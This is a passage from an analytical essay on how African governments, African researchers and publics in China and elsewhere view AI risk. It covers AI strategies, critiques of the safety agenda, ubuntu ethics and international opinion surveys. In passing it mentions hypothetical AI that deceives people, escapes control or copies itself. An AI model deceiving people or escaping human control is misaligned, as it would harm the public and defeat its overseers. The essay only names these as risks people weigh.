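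All 13 strategies got the top grade for emphasis on development. Attention to safety ranged from low in Senegal, Egypt and Zambia to high in Nigeria and Morocco, but the safety concerns were mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. The long-term dangers of more powerful AI hardly appeared. "Our slumber worries me more than AI," said Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed.

These results bear on a question left open in the discussion of India, whether Hinduism explains its government's optimism. The governments of mostly Muslim Senegal and mostly Christian Zambia also present AI chiefly as an opportunity, so a wish for development looks like the better explanation. Religion doesn't predict caution either, since Morocco and Senegal are both mostly Muslim and got opposite grades for safety. However, the grades depend on two readers' judgement, and the scale for enthusiasm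 can't be used to rank the governments because every strategy got the top mark.

Iluobe and Selvan themselves think African governments should pay more attention to long-term risks. They argue that decisions made now about infrastructure and standards will be hard to reverse, so countries should not wait until they have met their basic needs before working on safety.

### Whose catastrophe counts

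Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, who is helping to draft Kenya's AI policy, wants to change what counts as safety. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes model risks, such as a system's ability to deceive people, from deployment risks, which depend on who uses the system and where. Her examples include software that translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A model could make that mistake and still pass every test of whether it would help terrorists or escape control.

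Orembo considers the warnings about advanced models legitimate, but she objects that a few countries design the tests and so measure mainly the dangers they worry about. She also calls some deployment risks "existential", including credit scores that shut informal workers out of finance. This stretches the term, but using it is practical because it tends to attract attention and money.

Segun and his 24 co-authors describe how hard it is for African researchers to do their own testing. Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, and Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes. A survey of AI policy in 41 African countries found activity on AI safety and reliability in only 11. Segun and his co-authors also fear dependence on American and Chinese cloud companies, and link this to the long history of foreign powers undermining African sovereignty.

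They propose five things:

- an approach to AI policy based on human rights;
- an African AI safety institute;
- public education about AI;
- an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages;
- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety.

One of their headings includes "loss of control", but the examples under it are armed groups that might hijack military AI, Russia's Wagner Group mercenaries, and extremists who use AI for propaganda. The danger in these examples is that the wrong people will control AI. One sense of the term in China's safety framework similarly concerns terrorists.

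The colonial objection is more radical. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on the Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats prosperous white Westerners as if they were all of humanity. The paper reports finding no attempt in the AI safety literature to address anti-Black racism, and concludes that AI safety "does not intend to save us all from catastrophic harm". Syed Mustafa Ali similarly claims that talk of existential risk protects white dominance. An opinion piece in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick attacked longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a leading moral priority, and argued that caring about future generations means solving today's development problems first.

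Researchers' silence about racism is evidence that they have neglected it, but it doesn't reveal their intentions or make extinction any less likely. The objection is stronger when it concerns who gets to speak for humanity, because only three of Africa's 54 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration.

Ireri and colleagues, who study catastrophic risk themselves, give a more concrete example. OpenAI and Anthropic have defined the harms they most want to prevent as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A $200 billion disaster would equal about 6% of Britain's yearly output but about 150% of Kenya's. Losing everything Kenya produces in a year, about $130 billion, wouldn't meet the financial threshold. Ireri and colleagues suggest a threshold of 5% of a country's yearly output instead, which would be about $6.5 billion for Kenya and $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe.

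### African researchers on catastrophe

Several of those researchers belong to the ILINA Program, a research group in Nairobi. In 2025 ILINA invited applicants for a fellowship to study, among other things, how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risks from AI. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023), by ILINA's coordinator Cecil Abungu with Malonza and Adan, examined what countries in the Global South could do about catastrophic risks.

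In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues describe six dangers. AI could take away the advantage of cheap labour, make wars more destructive, help autocrats stay in power, manipulate people who trust technology, and push aside local cultures. An AI with the wrong goals could also cause mass death, possibly extinction.

Abungu and colleagues add that mass death in the Global South would be especially unjust if it came from a technology that richer countries had built and mainly profited from. While critics distrust warnings of extinction because of the history of colonial domination, Abungu and colleagues see inequality between countries as a reason to demand influence over the technology before it is too late.

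Ireri and colleagues explain why the same AI failure might do more harm in a country with weak infrastructure. They divide risk into a hazard, a weakness that lets it do damage, and the number of people and systems exposed to it. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and one failing system can bring down others. This is already a practical question, because in January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

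Ireri and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955, as a warning. The campaign used much the same strategy everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in tropical Africa, where health services were too weak to support it. They fear that companies will make a similar mistake by testing AI in rich countries and assuming it will be safe elsewhere.

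The argument is convincing for accidents, epidemics and cyberattacks. It is weaker for extinction, because good hospitals and a reliable power grid wouldn't save Britain from a hostile superintelligence. Ireri and colleagues think unfamiliar conditions in Africa are more likely to expose faults that exist everywhere than to produce a distinctively African kind of misaligned AI, so African testing would be useful to other countries too. A country that relies less on computers might also give a rogue AI less to disrupt, at least at first.

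Work on present harms and work on catastrophe overlap more in Africa than in the United States. Abungu, Stephanie Kasaon and Jonathan Shock helped write both Segun's agenda and Ireri's paper. Britain and Canada fund some of this research, including the hub at the University of Cape Town that the Global Center on AI Governance describes in *African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*. The same funding programme paid for Segun's agenda, which gives much more space to present harms than to catastrophe. This weakens a possible criticism that foreign funders brought the concern with catastrophe to Africa.

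### What ubuntu changes

Some writers think African philosophy could change how people reason about AI. They usually mean *ubuntu*, a moral idea common in southern Africa, often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". Sabelo Mhlambi wanted it to guide AI governance towards social harmony as well as individual dignity, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. Abeba Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), similarly puts relationships ahead of rationality as the basis of ethics. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) uses African communitarian ideas to rethink what it means to trust AI.

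Others doubt that ubuntu always adds much to these arguments. In *Ubuntu in AI Ethics*, Nyamnjoh (2025) warns that reducing Africa's contribution to this one word risks tokenism. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes a common pattern in which a writer lists problems with AI, praises ubuntu for its values of care and solidarity, and never explains what anyone should do differently.

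The same blog post has a better example in privacy. Data protection usually relies on each person's consent, but someone who gives a company a DNA sample also reveals information about relatives who never agreed to it. If people are persons through one another, one person's consent isn't enough, and the group should have some say over how companies use the data. This would change the rule on consent, though feminist ethics can lead to the same change. Group decisions also raise the question of who speaks for the group. Mensah and van Wynsberghe, whom the post discusses, warn that patriarchal readings of ubuntu can marginalise women.

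Ubuntu is less useful for preventing a machine from escaping control, since it offers engineers no way to stop a model from copying itself. It implies that a company shouldn't risk other people's lives without consulting them, but most Western liberals would agree with that.

In *Moral Duties Towards Future Generations*, Nyamudo (2026) uses ubuntu to argue that people not yet born have worth and that the living have duties to them. Abungu and colleagues likewise write that extinction would violate the care for future generations found in many communities' traditions, though they cite only a 1955 work on southern Africa as evidence. Someone who believes the living have duties to their descendants can therefore fear extinction without sharing transhumanist hopes.

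## What surveys show, and which explanations survive

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne study with funding from the consulting firm KPMG, found that 69% of people in China think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. Journalists often quote these figures when they compare public opinion on AI in different countries.

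They asked people how the benefits of AI compared with the risks "for you personally". Each person answered about AI in general or about one use of it, such as healthcare or hiring. The 69% therefore partly reflects what Chinese people think of AI in healthcare.

Other pollsters ask different questions. Ipsos asks about products and services that use AI. The figures on AI products in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) are Ipsos data, though the report is often quoted as if it were a separate survey. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned or more excited. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, used the World Values Survey, a long-running international study in which people say whether AI is good or bad for humanity.

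| Survey | When and where | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025; 48,340 people in 47 countries | Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks for you personally? | 42% yes overall; Nigeria 74%, China 69%, India 55%, Japan 41%, United States 35% |
| Ipsos, as reported by Stanford HAI | 2025; 30 countries | Do AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks? | 59% yes; 52% also said such products made them nervous |
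| Pew Research Center | Published October 2025; 25 countries | Are you more concerned or more excited? | In the median country, 34% more concerned and 16% more excited; about half of Americans more concerned, but only 16% of South Koreans |
| Flanders and Nungsari | 2024–25; 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories, without China or India | Is AI good or bad for humanity? | 57% of those who chose an answer said good |

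Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found that nearly equal numbers of people were excited and nervous about AI, and often the same people were both. People in Asia and Latin America were more positive on average. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which draws on the same 32-country survey, 35% of Americans called AI's present effect on society negative and 10% positive, while most thought it was mixed. People in Canada, Australia and Britain were also more nervous and less excited than those in most countries.

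Survey results conflict on whether attitudes toward AI are improving. Gillespie and colleagues found that the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 50% to 41% between 2022 and 2024 in the 17 countries they surveyed twice. Ipsos found growing optimism in many countries between 2022 and 2025, including a rise of 12 percentage points in Germany, where Gillespie and colleagues recorded a decline. The extra year may explain some of the difference. People may also have come to like AI products more while worrying more about the risks.

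Countries differ much more in what they hope to gain from AI than in how much they fear it. In the 47-country study, 79% of people in advanced economies and 78% in emerging ones were at least moderately concerned about AI's risks. Even in China, which had the lowest figure, 67% were. An earlier comparison of Germans and Chinese similarly found that the Chinese accepted AI more readily but did not fear it less.

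### Surveys about extinction

None of the questions in the table asks whether AI could escape human control or wipe out humanity. Gillespie and colleagues gave people a list of 13 risks that included hacking, job loss and misinformation, but not extinction. The World Values Survey question comes closest, but someone could answer that AI is bad for humanity because it puts people out of work.

In April 2024, Corvino and Li asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two leading universities, directly about extinction (*Survey*, 2024). They copied many of their questions from polls of American adults that YouGov and Rethink Priorities had run about a year earlier.

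| Subject | Chinese students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| A six-month pause in developing large AI systems | 35% for, 43% against | 51–61% for, 19–25% against |
| AI as a threat to the human race | 17% agreed, 64% disagreed | 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause extinction |
| AI becoming more intelligent than people | 50% expected it | 67% thought it at least moderately likely |
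| AI's effects on daily life | 49% worried little or not at all | 72% worried little or not at all |
| Most likely cause of human extinction | AI came last | AI came last |

The Chinese students were less inclined than the Americans to see AI as a threat to humanity. But they were more worried about its effects on their own lives, which doesn't fit the view that people in China are carefree about AI. Both groups ranked AI below nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as a cause of extinction.

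The 44% figure is less certain than it looks. Rethink Priorities got lower estimates than YouGov when it asked Americans about extinction within a set period, such as 10 or 50 years. When Corvino and Li asked the students which of AI's dangers concerned them most, existential risk was the second most common first choice, after surveillance. A person can think extinction is unlikely and still consider it the most serious thing AI could do.

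A Chinese poll by Yi Zeng's research centre also found limited support for a pause. About 27% wanted to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% wanted to pause all research on large models. But 91% wanted compulsory rules on ethics, safety and governance for large models used in social services. People who oppose a pause may therefore still want strict control of AI.

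Small studies can't fill the gap in the evidence. *AI Perceptions Across Cultures* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) asked 52 people in Germany and 60 in China about 71 possible developments, including an AI that views humans as a threat. The Chinese participants were more optimistic overall. However, each person rated only 15 of the developments, so each development received an average of about 11 German and 13 Chinese ratings. Even the overall comparison is weak, because the study recruited participants through friends and acquaintances.

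### What can distort the answers

Gillespie and colleagues used online panels, whose members in poorer countries tend to be younger, richer, more urban and better educated than the population. In their Chinese sample, 76% had a university degree, and only 10% were over 65, compared with 17% of the population. This probably makes China look keener on AI than it is, because young people and graduates tend to trust AI more. The differences between countries remained when the researchers adjusted for age and education. But people who join online panels may still differ from people of the same age and education who don't.

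Acquiescence, some people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are shown out of politeness, can also affect results. In Corvino and Li's survey, 80% of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Acquiescence could have raised that figure, but most of the same students disagreed that AI threatened humanity, so they weren't agreeing with everything. Acquiescence explains the 69% in the 47-country study even less well, because that question asked people to compare benefits with risks rather than to agree with a statement.

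Translation is harder to check. Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used a common Chinese phrase for "frontier AI", which suggests advanced technology more than a transformed society. Gillespie and colleagues had one translator translate the questions into each language and another translate them back into English. This catches mistakes, but even a correct translation can have different associations from the original.

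Chinese respondents may also be afraid to speak openly. The student survey was anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid. Their answers on the two most political questions matched government policy: 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61% doubted that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. However, most Americans also want regulation. Corvino later commented that the students he met seemed relaxed and mostly amused by the survey, though this is only his impression. Students also had no obvious reason to feel pressure to deny that AI threatens humanity, since their government had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

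### Differences within countries

National averages conceal most of the disagreement about AI. The results from the 47-country study allow a rough calculation of how much:

1. On average, about 42% of people in each country said that benefits outweighed risks. For a yes-or-no answer, the total variance between individuals is therefore 0.42 × 0.58, or about 0.244.
2. The national percentages range from 30% in Australia to 74% in Nigeria. Their variance around the average is about 0.009.
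3. Dividing the second number by the first gives slightly less than 4%.

Differences between countries therefore account for about 4% of the variation, and the rest is between people in the same country. Including only China and the United States raises the share between countries to just 12%. A gap of 34 percentage points can still matter a great deal in politics, but it isn't enough to guess what a particular Chinese or American person thinks.

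Flanders and Nungsari looked for values that could explain the differences between individuals. They sorted people into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using their opinions on AI. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged from 49% to 62%, and differences between the groups accounted for only 0.7% of the variation.

They also trained a program to predict people's opinions of AI from their answers to 287 other questions. Given one person who thought AI was good and one who thought it was bad, the program correctly identified which was which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best predictor was whether people thought science and technology made the world better. This finding is useful but not very surprising, and it doesn't explain why some people view science more favorably than others.

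The program's average score fell to 65% when Flanders and Nungsari trained it on 23 of the samples and tested it on the remaining one. For Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, it was barely better than guessing. People in different countries may like AI for different reasons, so a single explanation is unlikely to work everywhere.

### The AI race, religion and censorship

A country's place in the AI race does not explain public opinion well, though rivalry may still explain what governments do. If it did shape opinion, people in the leading countries should expect the most from AI. China fits this pattern, but Americans were more likely than people in any other country in the 2026 Ipsos survey to think AI would make their economy worse. Nigeria, the most positive country in the 47-country study, has no leading AI company.

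If religion explains attitudes to AI, countries with similar religious traditions should have similar attitudes. The four mostly Muslim countries that Flanders and Nungsari call "religious-traditional" fit this fairly well, since 66% of people there who gave an opinion thought AI was good for humanity. But that figure excludes many people in Egypt and Indonesia who had not heard of AI or had no opinion. A mostly secular group that includes Japan, Sweden and the United States came second with 61%, ahead of a more mixed, generally religious group with 57%.

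Religion doesn't explain the differences between individual countries any better. China and Japan share Buddhist and Confucian traditions but are 28 points apart in the 47-country study, and the two most positive countries are China, which is largely secular, and Nigeria, which is devoutly Christian and Muslim. In India, the share who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 72% to 55% in two years, too quickly for a change in Hindu ideas of time to be the cause. Religion may influence the stories people tell about AI, as with Kalki, without much affecting whether they like AI.

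If censorship explains positive views of AI, people should be more positive where the state controls the news, and they are in China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A 2019 study that Brauner and colleagues cite found that Chinese people who used more media saw more benefits in AI but not fewer risks. However, only 16% of South Koreans are mainly concerned about AI, even though their press is free.

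Censorship also explains too little about China itself. Job loss is among people's greatest concerns there, even though official media celebrate AI, and Chinese editors have been able to publish alarming predictions about superintelligence. Censors probably affect what people read about the government's use of AI more than whether they have heard that superintelligence could be dangerous. Survey data from Russia would help test the censorship explanation further, but neither the 47-country study nor the World Values Survey data covers Russia.

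### Everyday use, trust and growth

The New York Times article *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (March 2026) suggested that Chinese optimism about AI might come from how companies had deployed it and how officials and business leaders talked about it. If everyday use makes people like AI, the countries that use it most should be the most positive, and they are. In India, China, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, at least 80% of employees use AI regularly at work, and people in these six countries are also the most likely to say that its benefits outweigh its risks.

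But people who already like AI will also use it more, so changes over time are a better test. Over time, ratings of AI have mostly fallen as use has risen. In the United States, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 37% to 66% between 2022 and 2024, while the average rating of benefits against risks fell from 4.0 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale. Use rose in all 17 countries, and the rating fell in 15 of them. Use alone doesn't improve AI's reputation, though visible use may help when the products work well.

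Trust in government explains the differences between countries better. On this account, people will welcome AI if they think the authorities can control it. Most people in China, India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Norway have confidence in their government to use AI in the public interest, and all six countries are more positive about AI than average. At least half of Americans lack that confidence. In a statistical model by Gillespie and colleagues, institutional factors were the strongest predictor of trust in AI, with a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for perceived risks.

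The model probably exaggerates the role of government. Its institutional measure combines confidence in governments, companies, universities and hospitals with a belief that current rules make AI safe. Agreeing with all this is nearly the same as saying you trust AI. And 83% of people didn't know of any law or policy on AI in their country, so many of their opinions about the rules must have been guesses. The six countries with high confidence in government don't include Nigeria but do include Norway, which is only 3 points more positive about AI than average. Flanders and Nungsari found that confidence in government sometimes predicted a worse opinion of AI once they took other answers into account.

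The remaining explanation is that people who have seen technology improve their lives expect AI to do the same. China built about 50,000 kilometres of high-speed railway in just over twenty years, and many Chinese people went straight from cash to paying by phone. In emerging economies, 50% of people said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 38% in advanced ones. South Korea and Singapore, which became rich within living memory, are more positive about AI than most other rich countries. Japan, where rapid growth ended more than thirty years ago, is close to the average.

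Past growth fits less well elsewhere. Nigerian incomes have hardly grown in the past decade, while Poland has grown quickly since the 1990s and is no more positive about AI than average. Expected gains fit better. A Nigerian who can't easily see a doctor has more to gain from a medical chatbot than a Norwegian does, and people in emerging economies do expect more benefits from AI. This explanation also best matches the African and Indian governments' emphasis on development. But it can't explain Brazil on its own, where the share who thought benefits outweighed risks fell from 71% to 44% in two years. Trust and expected gains explain the most, though neither explains every country.

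### The last bus

An essay in Asterisk magazine explains Chinese optimism about AI as partly a fear of being left behind. It starts with the reform of state-owned companies in the 1990s, under the slogan "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". More than 24 million state workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. In Tiexi, an industrial district of the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were laid off.

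Along with their wages, these workers lost the housing, medical care, pensions and childcare that their work unit, or *danwei*, had provided. Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold in ten years. Because some people were getting rich as others were ruined, many concluded that those who failed had been lazy or slow to adapt. Officials encouraged this view by describing the changes as inevitable and telling people to seize new opportunities.

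The anthropologist Xiang Biao called the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality. People believe they must seize the current opportunity because there won't be another, and they believe the same about the next one. Around 2000 the opportunity was English, which crowds practised by shouting phrases in stadiums, and later it was computer programming. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses in AI, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install an AI agent called OpenClaw. People kept installing it after the government warned about its security.

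According to the essay, polls can't distinguish this fear from enthusiasm. A person who thinks AI will take their job may still call it beneficial, because learning to use it seems the only way to survive.

Some of the survey evidence fits this argument. Job loss is a leading concern in China. According to the essay, 49% of people there expect AI to replace jobs, although 95% are willing to accept it. The argument also explains why the students could worry about AI in their own lives and still oppose a pause, since people who fear being left behind by AI don't necessarily want its development to stop.

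Other evidence is less favourable to the essay's suggestion that people may call AI beneficial because they think the nation needs it, whatever it does to them. Gillespie and colleagues asked about benefits "for you personally". They also measured worry separately, and between 2022 and 2024 average worry fell slightly in China while it rose in the other 16 countries. People who are afraid of being left behind might not describe this as worry about AI, but hidden fear would be more plausible if some of it had shown up in the answers about worry.

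The fear is also common outside China. Across all 47 countries, 48% of employees were concerned about being left behind if they didn't use AI at work. People in Nigeria and Egypt, who did not live through China's layoffs, also combine high hopes for AI with a strong fear of losing jobs. The layoffs may have strengthened the fear in China, but the essay offers no survey evidence that they did.

Researchers could test this by comparing regions. If the layoffs are the cause, people in the north-east should feel more pressure to keep up with AI than people of the same age, income and education in the Pearl River Delta, and the difference should be largest among those whose parents lost their jobs. A survey could also ask whether people would still want to use AI if nobody else did. Enthusiasts would say yes, while people who were only afraid of falling behind would probably be relieved not to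 use it.
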